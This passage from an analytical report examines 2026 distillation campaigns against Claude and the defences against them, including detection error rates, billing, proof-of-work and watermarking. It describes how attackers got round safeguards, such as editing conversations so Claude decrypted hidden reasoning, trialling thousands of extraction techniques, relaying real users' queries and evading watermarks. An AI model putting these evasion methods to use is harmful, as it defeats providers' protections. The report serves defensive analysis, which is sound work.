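| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
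| Zhipu | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total |
| SenseTime | – | no total |

The September figures add up to about 190 million, more than eleven times the February total. Anthropic may have become better at finding campaigns, so extraction may have grown by less than that. But the figures do show that DeepSeek and Moonshot continued despite public exposure and closed accounts.

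The Alibaba campaign is the clearest case of extraction that was detected but not prevented. In a letter of 10 June, reported by The Standard, Anthropic told two US senators that it had counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. If that count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges in the September report took place after 5 June, at about 2.2 million a day. Anthropic would then have lost four fifths of the data after it had identified the campaign. If the June count was incomplete, Anthropic had overlooked much of a campaign it was already investigating. When Anthropic banned the pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

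Some of the attackers' accounts were very quiet:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba on its busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 850 |
| Zhipu's collection of reasoning | 770,609 in 10 days | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 in 20 days | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Requests relayed by Moonshot | almost 300,000 in 10 days | 5,380 | about 6 |

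Alibaba's accounts made enough requests for volume to be a useful signal. An ordinary user might make six or thirteen requests a day, so at those rates, monitoring each account's volume would have revealed nothing unless the requests were distributed very unevenly.

#### Real customers' questions

The requests that Moonshot relayed were also ordinary in content. They came from people who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Moonshot silently forwarded their questions to Claude, showed them Claude's replies, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did the same with selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi answered its users itself, but later replayed their saved conversations to Claude to generate training data.

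Khilar had expected such relays to be the hardest extraction to detect, but Anthropic has now found several. That is encouraging for account-level detection, since real questions contain little that a text detector could flag. However, Anthropic doesn't say what first drew its attention to these relays, and it may have been some very odd requests that the laboratories were also sending. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded references that Claude returns in place of its raw reasoning, then opened new sessions and got Claude to turn the references back into text. A laboratory that wanted only the final answers would not have needed to send such requests.

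One laboratory also tested which techniques would extract Claude's reasoning, sending over 12,000 requests that each used a different one. Anthropic's defences blocked the vast majority, but the laboratory built a larger campaign from the techniques that succeeded. When an attacker can run thousands of trials, the average blocking rate matters less than whether any technique works.

#### Transcripts bought from resellers

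SenseTime got some of its training data without querying Claude, by buying transcripts from data vendors. The vendors had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations. The questions came from real users with their own purposes and reached Claude through accounts that SenseTime did not hold, so even a perfect query detector could at most have identified the intermediaries. SenseTime did use Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, which may be how Anthropic learned of the purchases.

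According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect customers' conversations with those models.

Anthropic now tries to attribute a whole network to an organisation before acting, because banning single accounts achieves little. It also requires some suspicious customers to prove their identity. The most effective defence in the report, though, may have been Claude Fable 5's safeguards on hacking. Zhipu wanted the model's hacking skills, but the safeguards degraded its results, and it gave up. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, which they judged less well protected.

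### The joint advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory on 8 September 2026. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the name Zhipu uses outside China) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They recommend that American AI companies do three things:

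- look for anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, including the signs of unusual use described above;
- subtly alter the answers to suspected extraction requests, so that they are worth less as training data;
- share information with other model providers, cloud companies and resellers, to reveal campaigns that no single company can see whole.

The recommendation to share information follows from how the campaigns work. Zhipu, for example, had another company's model solve hacking problems and used Claude mainly to grade the solutions. Either company alone would have seen only part of that operation. But the companies that would have to cooperate are competitors, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies don't specify who would organise the exchange or what legal protection the participants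 would have.

Altering answers works only if the operator already suspects the right accounts. SecureWorld reports that the agencies want companies to alter answers secretly, for instance by shortening the reasoning or changing the style, because an attacker who knew would switch accounts. But the agencies also describe attackers who check the quality of the answers for signs of countermeasures. Honest customers who are suspected are less likely to run such checks, so they may notice the changes later than attackers do.

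The advisory is weaker evidence that the campaigns took place than its official origin suggests. Some of it repeats what companies had already published, such as MiniMax's change of target within 24 hours, so it doesn't independently confirm those points. SecureWorld also notes that the agencies offer no direct evidence for their statement that the Chinese government probably knew. Part of the chronology can't be right. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models from which DeepSeek extracted data by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, eight months after R1 came out.

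### What the accused companies and China replied

DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's memo, and neither did Alibaba to questions about Anthropic's letter. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a related accusation against Moonshot. He said it had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop its Kimi K3 model, using an internal platform that switched between methods of access "to avoid detection", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. DW (2026) reported that Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation and attributed it to original improvements in the model's architecture.

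A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying that they "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the charge against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

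These replies don't address the payment records, the synchronised traffic or the metadata, but the accused haven't seen this evidence and can hardly rebut it. Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns with "high confidence" and that industry partners confirmed some of the attributions. Outsiders can't check the underlying records, so they have to rely on Anthropic's word. The secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the records would expose customers' data and teach attackers what to hide.

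Anthropic is an interested party, since it competes with the laboratories it accuses and used the February disclosure to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) similarly complains that Google's assessment of threats to its own products presents the company as both victim and hero. Still, three rival companies reported much the same thing, and details as specific as 273 accounts and 770,609 exchanges seem unlikely to be invented. There is good evidence that large campaigns took place, but much less public evidence of who ordered each one and what they did with the answers.

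### How many campaigns went unnoticed

Nobody knows how many campaigns took place, so nobody can calculate what share the companies found. Anthropic doesn't estimate the total, and it didn't report in either of its disclosures how many innocent accounts it closed, although it published error rates for some newer defences in October 2026.

The two lists of accused laboratories can't reliably show how many others escaped detection, because the lists aren't independent. Anthropic named seven laboratories and the agencies, which drew on what companies had disclosed, named six. Five were on both lists, for a total of eight. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in a later, independent one. Applied to the lists, this method gives 7 × 6 / 5, or about eight laboratories, which would mean that hardly any escaped. However, a laboratory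 that hid well from Anthropic would probably be missing from both lists.

The accusation about Kimi K3 may involve a campaign that Anthropic missed. The agencies agree with the White House that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Anthropic, which runs Fable, says in its September report that Moonshot's requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, a different model. The only distillation case it mentions that involved Fable or a model of its class is Zhipu's. The government may have been wrong, Anthropic may have left the case out, or Moonshot may have copied Fable on that scale without Anthropic noticing.

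The known campaigns are also likely to be the easier ones to find. A laboratory in China has to use false identities, proxies and resellers to reach Claude, and account-level detection picks up exactly these. A firm elsewhere could open an account in its own name, pay with its own card and train a competing model on the answers. Google found that extraction attempts came from private companies and researchers all over the world, many of whom would not have needed a proxy network.

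An operator could roughly estimate what share of extraction campaigns it misses by hiring people to run campaigns through commercial resellers and counting how many its analysts found. The resulting detection rate would apply only to the kinds of attacker the operator thought to imitate. Anthropic reports no such test in its two disclosures.

### How much the copying mattered

A missed campaign does little harm if the answers are of little use. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, judged from the February figures that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to make a noticeable difference. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with the roughly 20 billion Olmo 3 used for the comparable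 stage of training. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but he did not think it was a crucial factor in the laboratories' abilities.

There are two technical reasons for that doubt. First, answers from a stronger model sometimes make the student worse, so using them well is a research problem. Second, the best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising on tasks and getting a score for each attempt. The attempts must come from the model in training, so a laboratory can't buy them from a competitor.

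The September figures weaken the first part of Lambert's judgement. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks were about 80 times its February total. If exchanges are as long as Lambert assumed, Alibaba's 151 million would contain between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. But an exchange is not necessarily a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and several laboratories also used Claude to grade their own models' work or to write software. Grading avoids part of Lambert's objection about reinforcement learning, because a laboratory's own model can make the attempts and Claude can score them.

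Anthropic says that its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Just Security cites the Brookings Institution as observing that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories come close to American ones with far less computing power. But a writer at Interconnected expects that losing access would be only a temporary setback, because others could supply the data, and that small independent laboratories would be hit hardest. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole, so they can't settle the matter. Measuring its contribution to even one model would require training that model again without the copied answers and comparing the two versions, which only the accused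 laboratories are in a position to do.

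## What detection costs legitimate users

Nearly all of an operator's customers are honest, so even an accurate detector can flag more honest customers than extractors. Suppose that 100 of a million accounts are extracting the model, and that a detector flags 95% of extraction accounts and 0.1% of honest ones. It would flag 95 extraction accounts and about 1,000 honest ones, so a flagged account would have only a 9% chance of being an extraction account (95 out of 1,095).

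Even a perfect detection rate would add only five correct alarms. The share of accounts that are extracting matters far more. If 5,000 of the million accounts were extracting, about the size of the pool that worked for Alibaba, the same detector would raise 4,750 correct alarms and 995 wrong ones. An operator can therefore trust its alarms more during a large campaign than when few accounts are extracting.

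A second check can remove most of the errors. Suppose an analyst checks the payment records of all 1,095 flagged accounts, and confirms 90% of the extraction accounts and 5% of the honest ones. The operator then closes about 86 extraction accounts and 50 honest ones. This works only if the second check uses evidence the detector didn't use. An analyst who rereads the same queries will probably find them odd for the same reason the detector did, and may confirm hundreds of honest accounts.

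The harm also depends on how the operator responds to an alarm. Closing the account of a firm that has built a product on the model may shut the product down, while passing one request to a weaker model gives the firm one worse answer. It makes sense to respond mildly to weak evidence and close accounts only on strong evidence, although a mild response lets an extractor keep its account.

These figures are for a single round of checks. If the operator repeats the check every month and the errors fall at random, it will wrongly flag nearly 12,000 of the honest accounts at least once in a year.

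### Errors per request, per window and per account

A false-positive rate of 0.1% can be good or bad, depending on what the operator counts. The table shows a customer's chance of at least one false alarm at three false-positive rates, assuming errors are independent. The middle column uses the 0.3% rate that Liu, Guo and Dong measured for their MMD detector.

| Requests the customer sends | 0.1% per request | 0.3% per window of 1,500 | 0.1% per account |
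|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | no full window | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | no full window | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | practically certain | 18% | 0.1% |

If the false alarm rate applies to each request, the heaviest users get nearly all the false alarms. That may be tolerable if each one blocks only one request, but it would be disastrous if the operator closed an account at the first alarm.

In practice the errors are correlated. If a program wraps every question in the same instructions, a detector will tend to classify all of its requests the same way. An average error rate of 0.1% per request could therefore mean that every customer loses one request in a thousand, or that the detector blocks every request from a few customers and none from anyone else.

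Operators sometimes report alarm rates in other units. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* gives a rate per session for the model's safeguards at its release. That figure includes correct alarms as well as false ones and covers safeguards against several kinds of misuse, so readers can't derive a false-positive rate for extraction detection from it.

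### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published the first substantial figures from an operator on how well its defences work. According to its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the company measured this in tokens of Claude's reasoning.

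Anthropic focuses on the reasoning because it is valuable training material. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the announcement, Xu Chao (许超) writes that Anthropic trained surrogates on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. The surrogate trained with the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, compared with 71.8% for the one trained with only summaries of the reasoning.

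The level of these scores means little. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that some of the tests are flawed and that material from the benchmark has leaked into models' training. The gap of 8.6 points is better evidence, since both surrogates were scored on the same flawed test. It suggests that hiding the reasoning makes a copy noticeably worse but still capable at programming. These two scores can't show how capable the model was before any training on Claude's output.

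#### Limits on editing a conversation

One of the new defences does not try to identify extractors. Claude reasons before it answers, and customers who use it through the programming interface receive this reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block". They send the block back with their next message so that Claude can continue where it left off. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that attackers used this by changing the conversation before the block, which could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it.

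The interface now checks that each reasoning block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, it returns an error. Developers can choose to have the affected blocks removed instead, but Claude then answers without seeing its earlier reasoning.

Honest developers edit conversations too. Their software may shorten the older part of a long conversation to save space, insert a reminder, or give the model a new tool halfway through a task. Anthropic acknowledges that such edits are legitimate and offers replacements for the common ones, but developers may have to rewrite their software to use them. Until then, those who have the blocks removed can pay for significantly more output, because Claude may have to work things out again.

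At first the rule applied only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, since Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts. Checking only a group where abuse is more common reduces the share of alarms that are false. If 90 of the 100 extractors in the earlier example were among 50,000 new accounts, a detector applied only to those accounts would raise about 86 correct alarms and 50 false ones. With Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, however, Anthropic extended the rule to every account. Such a rule involves no false accusations, but it affects every user to some degree, as does a watermark that alters the answers.

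#### The classifier

Xu describes a second defence that does assess requests, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, including requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or to write it inside particular tags. In a two-stage design, a first check that takes little compute usually examines everything, and a more careful one examines what the first flags. This limits false alarms in the same way as the analyst's review above.

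The classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Xu does not give the unit, but it is probably per request, since a classifier of this kind checks requests one by one. An operator with 100 million honest requests a day could then block up to 100,000 of them by mistake. Each error denies a customer one answer but does not close their account.

The rate is probably low largely because the task is narrow. The classifier looks for people who ask for hidden reasoning, which few customers have cause to do. A classifier for extraction in general would have to distinguish an attacker's ordinary questions from a customer's, which the detectors described earlier could not do reliably. Neither of these defences stops someone who wants only Claude's final answers, because they can get those without editing a conversation or asking for hidden reasoning.

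#### Charges, limits and bans

The third defence makes repeated attempts expensive. In June, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) told customers that Anthropic did not charge for the input of a request that its classifiers blocked before any answer began. That was fair to customers blocked by mistake, but it also let attackers experiment cheaply, and one laboratory had tried over 12,000 techniques. According to Xu, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests again since 24 September, but only where the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Accounts with repeated attempts also get tighter usage limits.

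Charging for blocked requests affects users very unevenly. If a classifier blocks a share *b* of someone's requests, each answer costs 1/(1 − *b*) times the normal price. An honest customer with 0.1% of requests blocked pays about 0.1% more per answer. An attacker pays ten times the normal price if 90% of requests are blocked, and a hundred times if 99% are. But these are averages, and a developer whose software happens to trigger the classifier at every request would pay full price and get no answers.

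Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. A quick ban limits how much an attacker can collect, but leaves less time for a second check. The 0.1% rate applies only to the classifier, so it doesn't show how many of the banned accounts had honest owners.

#### What the reduction is worth

Anthropic's figure covers only what the company notices, so it leaves out distillers that went undetected both before and after the change, as well as those that collected only final answers. The range is also wider than it looks, since anywhere from 1% to 10% of the earlier amount remains. If the same cut applied to the 151 million exchanges of the Alibaba campaign, the reasoning from 1.5 to 15 million of them would still get out. Even so, a tenfold reduction within months is the best result any operator has reported against determined attackers,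 and the restrictions on honest customers seem modest in comparison.

Distillers are customers, and Xu reports that Anthropic also gave up a meaningful amount of revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic. An operator that does nothing keeps that money and annoys no honest customers, at least in the short run. Anthropic has urged other companies to adopt similar defences, because attackers can otherwise move to the model that is easiest to copy.

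### Who gets caught by mistake

Detectors are most likely to wrongly flag customers whose legitimate work resembles extraction. Researchers who evaluate models send long lists of test questions, often on one subject and often from several accounts at once. In Khilar's simulation, accounts that tested a model on school mathematics set off one detector as often as accounts that were copying it. Safety researchers who study how a model reasons may ask for its reasoning directly, and Anthropic's classifier blocks such requests.

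Firms that produce training data with permission are in an even harder position, because they really are distilling. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its model to create competing AI systems. A firm whose contract allows it to train a small model for its own use may send the same requests as one that breaks the terms. The operator knows which customers have permission and can exempt them, but this helps only firms that knew to ask for an exemption.

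Heavy automated users are at risk of being wrongly flagged because they send so many requests. A program that sorts a company's incoming mail may make thousands of similar requests a day, at a steady rate and at all hours. As the table above shows, even a very accurate check of each request will eventually flag the program by mistake. Its volume and regular timing would also raise suspicion.

Customers who share a proxy or a reseller's accounts can also come under suspicion for what other people do. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes resellers that split subscriptions among several users, and others that use accounts opened with stolen credit cards. When an operator bans these accounts, people who only wanted cheap access lose it along with the extractors. They may lose less than it seems, because some resellers supply an inferior model without telling customers. A model sold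 as "Gemini-2.5" answered 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with nearly 84% for Gemini-2.5 through Google's own interface.

#### Telling customers that they are under suspicion

It makes a large difference to flagged customers whether the operator tells them they were flagged. Claude Fable 5 at first downgraded some suspected requests for AI development without informing the customer. After complaints, Anthropic apologised in June 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). It explained that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust and takes longer to build. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target and very few false positives. Anthropic nevertheless called its choice of an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests now visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8 or are refused with a stated reason.

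The decision conflicts with the American security agencies' advice, given three months later, to secretly alter the answers sent to suspected extractors. Secrecy hinders attackers, but an honest researcher who unknowingly receives degraded answers may publish wrong results about the model, and a firm may choose a competitor's product after an unfair test. Neither can complain about degraded answers they don't know about, so the operator never learns that it misclassified them and will tend to underestimate its false-positive rate.

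Even a visible downgrade can last longer than the request that caused it. Bricken and colleagues warn developers that a blocked request will be blocked again if resubmitted, because the offending text is still in the conversation. They advise staying with the weaker model until the conversation ends. They add that developers have to ask for the weaker model in every request, or their programs will receive a refusal instead.

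### Identity checks and stored queries

An operator can let flagged customers clear themselves by proving who they are. Anthropic already asks some suspicious customers to do this, and its programme for security professionals shows what a fuller check might involve. Anthropic's safeguards against hacking also block some defensive work, so people who do that work can apply to have the safeguards adjusted. They must give details of the organisation and the applicant, describe the work, and agree to follow certain security controls. A large company can fill in the forms in an afternoon, but an independent researcher, or someone with good reason to stay anonymous, may find it easier to give up.

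An identity check also tests for false names rather than extraction. LawAI, in a commentary on American law, considers false identities more serious legally than breaching a company's terms. But a firm that extracts a model under its own name passes the check easily, although the operator at least knows whom to hold responsible if it later finds a copy.

Detection reduces privacy even for customers who never set off an alarm. A detector that compares queries has to store them, or at least something calculated from them. The least active accounts in the 2026 campaigns made about six requests a day. At that rate, an account takes 250 days to fill a window of 1,500 requests, so an operator that wanted to judge each account on its own would have to store every customer's queries for over eight months. Storing embeddings instead of text reduces the exposure, but embeddings still reveal what a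 query was about.

Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms with confidential records, pay for a service because it does not keep their data. Under its programme for security professionals, Anthropic grants the adjustment only if data retention is switched on, so these customers have to choose between getting the adjustment and leaving retention off. An equivalent exemption for extraction would probably need the same condition, since the operator could not otherwise check that the customer was still doing what the application described.

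Some security measures can also protect privacy. On several recent models, Claude can read a thinking block only for the account that created it or a linked account. Anthropic introduced this restriction partly to stop distillers from moving the blocks they had collected to new accounts after a ban. It also protects honest customers whose transcripts leak, because the encrypted reasoning may contain private information.

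### Making suspicious queries more expensive

All these responses require the operator to decide at some point that a customer is suspicious. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, proposed a graded response without such a decision. Every customer has to solve a small computing puzzle before reading an answer, and the puzzle gets harder as the customer's queries appear to reveal more. They designed the scheme for image classifiers:

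1. The operator trains up to 250 extra models, called teachers, on separate parts of the training data. The teachers vote on the label of each incoming image. If they agree, the answer reveals little about the training data, and if they are divided it reveals more.
2. The operator converts the vote into a cost and adds it to the account's running total.
3. It compares this total with the total that an ordinary customer would have reached after the same number of queries. The time that the next puzzle should take grows exponentially with the difference.
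4. The customer's computer searches for a piece of text that, when appended to a given string and put through a scrambling function, yields a number starting with *k* binary zeros. This takes 2^*k* attempts on average, so each additional zero doubles the work. The operator can check the solution in a single step.

The cost in step 2 depends on how likely the winning label would be to lose if someone added random noise to the votes. This probability is at most

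½ Σ erfc((*n** − *n*ᵢ) / 2*σ*),

where *n** is the number of votes for the winner, *n*ᵢ the votes for each other label and *σ* the amount of noise. The function erfc equals 1 at zero and falls quickly towards 0. With *σ* = 10, a unanimous vote of 250 teachers gives practically zero. If 90 vote for "7", 80 for "1", and the rest divide evenly among the other eight digits, the result is 24%.

Dziedzic and colleagues compared an ordinary customer with two extractors, Knockoff nets and MixMatch. Knockoff nets used unrelated photographs. MixMatch used realistic images, and trained its surrogate on the ones the victim had labeled plus an equal number that it never submitted. The table gives the total time each of the three needed for its queries, before and after the operator introduced the puzzles.

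| Victim's task | Ordinary customer | Knockoff nets | MixMatch | Accuracy of MixMatch's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 74 s → 84 s | 74 s → 21,283 s | 59 s → 67 s | 99.5% |
| House numbers | 833 s → 859 s | 833 s → 33,413 s | 278 s → 286 s | 97.2% |
| Animals and vehicles | 148 s → 182 s | 148 s → 23,921 s | 132 s → 163 s | 91.7% |

Ordinary customers waited between 3% and 23% longer, well below the doubling that Dziedzic and colleagues were willing to accept. Knockoff nets took 40 to 290 times as long. MixMatch, however, had the same small delay as an ordinary customer because its queries were ordinary images, and it produced the best surrogates of the three tasks. A graded penalty still has the problem that Atli and colleagues pointed out for detectors, but it makes the consequences of a mistake less severe.

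Legitimate customers can still be mistaken for attackers. The simulated ordinary customers drew random images from the kind of data the operator built the model for, but a customer with unusual legitimate images, such as a clinic with an old scanner, would make the teacher models disagree and so face harder puzzles. The clinic would still get its answers, which it would not if the operator closed its account.

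Dziedzic and colleagues note that customers with faster hardware solve the puzzles sooner, which favours a well-equipped laboratory over a student with an old laptop. The 21,283 seconds in the first row are less than six hours, and an attacker can spread the puzzles across many machines. Solving the puzzles also wastes energy, so Dziedzic and colleagues suggest that customers might instead prove that they had waited for a set time, although this requires special hardware.

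An attacker could weaken the scheme further by dividing the queries among a hundred accounts. The penalty rises exponentially with each account's running total, so keeping the totals small avoids most of it. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that each account would still have to solve puzzles. They also propose setting the difficulty for each query separately, but left that version for later work. The scheme has a clear advantage over most detectors because the operator stores only a single number for each account and no queries.

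Nobody is likely to use this exact method for a large language model, since it would mean training dozens of further models to estimate what each answer reveals. Operators can charge money instead, as Anthropic now does for blocked requests. A charge wastes no electricity and doesn't depend on the customer's hardware, but a well-funded laboratory can afford it more easily than an honest customer with a small budget.

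## How a watermark passes into a copy, and what it costs

An operator that watermarks every answer doesn't have to decide which customers are suspicious, but honest customers get marked answers too. The mark helps only if it survives the attacker's training and the operator can later find it in the copy.

### Why a mark in the victim need not reach the copy

Researchers designed the first neural network watermarks to catch thieves who copy a model's file. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) explains that the owner adds such a mark during training. The owner can hide it in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but finding it then requires access to the suspect model's weights. The owner can also train the model to give wrong answers to a small set of secret inputs, such as labelling a hundred particular pictures of a "3" as "8". Anyone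 who knows the pictures can then check a suspect model by querying it.

A stolen file contains both kinds of mark, but a surrogate usually contains neither. The attacker trains the surrogate's weights separately, using only the victim model's answers to queries that will almost never include the owner's secret pictures. On other pictures, a marked model gives much the same answers as an unmarked one, so the attacker's training data contains no trace of the mark.

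A large network has spare capacity, so it can learn the secret responses as isolated exceptions. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020) describes a way to prevent this. The owner trains the victim to use the same internal features for the secret inputs as for its ordinary task. A surrogate that learns the task well should then learn the secret responses too, even though the attacker never sent those inputs, and removing those responses should reduce the surrogate's accuracy. However, the owner has to train the victim in this way and choose the inputs carefully to balance the watermark's durability against the victim's accuracy.

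### DAWN and its deliberate errors

Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, put the mark into the answers instead, so the operator doesn't have to retrain the victim. They designed it for image classifiers:

1. *Selecting queries.* The operator runs each incoming image, together with a secret key, through a hash function. The result is a number that looks random to anyone without the key. If the first half of the number falls below a threshold, the operator marks the answer.
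2. *Answering wrongly.* For a marked image, the operator uses the second half of the number to shuffle the victim's highest probabilities among their labels, and returns the wrong label that results.
3. *Keeping the record.* The operator stores each account's marked images with their wrong labels. It also publishes a hash of this record on a public, dated list. The hash commits the operator to the record without revealing it.
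4. *Testing a suspect.* The operator gives the record to a trusted judge, who sends the marked images to the suspect model. If the model returns more than half of the wrong labels, the judge declares it a surrogate.

The mark passes into the copy because large networks memorise their training data, including the errors. The same image gets the same answer every time, whichever account sends it, so an attacker can't expose the errors by repeating a question and taking the most common answer.

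#### The chance of an innocent match

An unrelated model might return some of the wrong labels by coincidence. Szyller and colleagues assume that it matches each mark with probability 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of classes. The chance that it matches more than half of *T* marks is then

*P* = Σ C(*T*, *k*) (1/*m*)^*k* (1 − 1/*m*)^(*T*−*k*),

where the sum runs over every *k* greater than *T*/2, and C(*T*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* marks out of *T*. With five marks and ten classes, the chance of exactly three matches is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%. Four or five matches add only 0.05%.

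| Marks | Matches needed | Chance that an unrelated ten-class model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 21 | 11 | about 1 in 700,000 |
| 109 | 55 | about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ |

DAWN's stated confidence is 1 − 2⁻⁶⁴, which allows an error probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. The last row is far below that because the operator may test one suspect against many customers' records, and each record adds a chance of a coincidental match. With a million customers, each test has to be a million times stricter. A million times 2 × 10⁻²⁶ is 2 × 10⁻²⁰, which is within the limit.

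The result depends heavily on the assumed 1/*m*. If an innocent model matched each mark with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, it would pass one test in about 160,000, so about six of the million records would wrongly identify it as a copy.

Whether 0.1 is too low depends on the images. If a marked image is a clear "7", an accurate innocent model will label it "7" and rarely match the wrong label. But many extractors send photographs that belong to none of the victim's classes. The wrong label then comes from those the victim rated as likely, and an independently trained model could easily choose the same one. An operator could get better evidence than the formula provides by testing its marks on models it knows to be innocent.

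#### The cost in wrong answers

The operator has to plant enough marks before the attacker has enough answers for a usable surrogate. The share of wrong answers is therefore the number of marks divided by the number of queries the attacker needs. Szyller and colleagues calculated it for six victims, taking the number of queries from earlier attacks:

| Victim's task | Queries needed | Marks | Wrong answers | Marks the surrogate reproduced |
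|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 25,600 | 109 | 0.426% | 100% |
| Road signs, small model | 25,520 | 47 | 0.184% | 98% |
| Road signs, large model | 100,000 | 47 | 0.047% | 100% |
| Animals and vehicles, small model | 160,000 | 109 | 0.068% | 71% |
| Animals and vehicles, large model | 100,000 | 109 | 0.109% | 100% |
| Varied objects | 100,000 | 27 | 0.027% | 94% |

A customer who sends 10,000 images would receive about 43 deliberate errors from the digit classifier and about three from the classifier of varied objects. These are few compared with the errors the models make anyway. But deliberate errors also fall on easy images, where a customer has no reason to expect one.

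The share of wrong answers is low only because these attacks needed so many queries. If 1,000 queries were enough to copy a ten-class model, the operator would still need 109 marks and would have to make 11% of all answers wrong.

Using several accounts does not keep the marks out of the surrogate, because the operator selects images regardless of who sent them. But each account's record then contains fewer marks. To prove the case against each of 35 accounts separately, the operator would have to return 35 times as many wrong answers, bringing them to just under 1% of answers for varied objects and 15% for digits. An operator that already knew the accounts belonged together could combine their records instead.

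#### How much the mark withstands

An attacker can train the surrogate with techniques that discourage memorisation. In the test on animals and vehicles, one of these left a small surrogate with only 25% of its 250 marks, while its accuracy was 77%, compared with 79% without the technique. Szyller and colleagues reply that with that many marks, the judge could accept as few as 20% matches. By their formula, though, an unrelated ten-class model would reach 20% about twice in a million tests. An operator with a million records to try could therefore expect one or two false matches, and the test would no longer provide the stated confidence.

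Attackers can also extract a second copy from their own surrogate, using new queries, and keep that copy instead. The surrogate returns no deliberate errors on these queries, so the second copy never learns them. When the attacker had a large supply of photographs, the second copy reproduced only 10% to 18% of the marks and was 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points less accurate than the first. Attackers who had to make most of their images lost 8 to 22 points of accuracy.

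Szyller and colleagues accept that DAWN cannot protect a model from attackers with unlimited natural images, but consider such attackers unusual. The limitation matters here because an attacker with enough realistic images to escape query detection probably also has enough for a second extraction.

They also report that pruning, which sets some of the surrogate's weights to zero, removes the mark only by ruining the model. One of their results contradicts this. With half its weights set to zero, the surrogate of the large road-sign model was still 97.4% accurate, but its share of reproduced marks fell from 73% to 33%, below the threshold of one half. (They give the starting share as 73% in this test and 100% in the main one.) The attacker would not know how much pruning was enough, but could prune as far as accuracy allowed.

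### Marks in a language model's choice of words

Watermarking text can do less harm to the output than returning a false label, because several words will often do equally well. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common method that favours certain words. Before choosing each word, the model hashes a secret key and the last few words to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a constant *δ* to the score of every green word.

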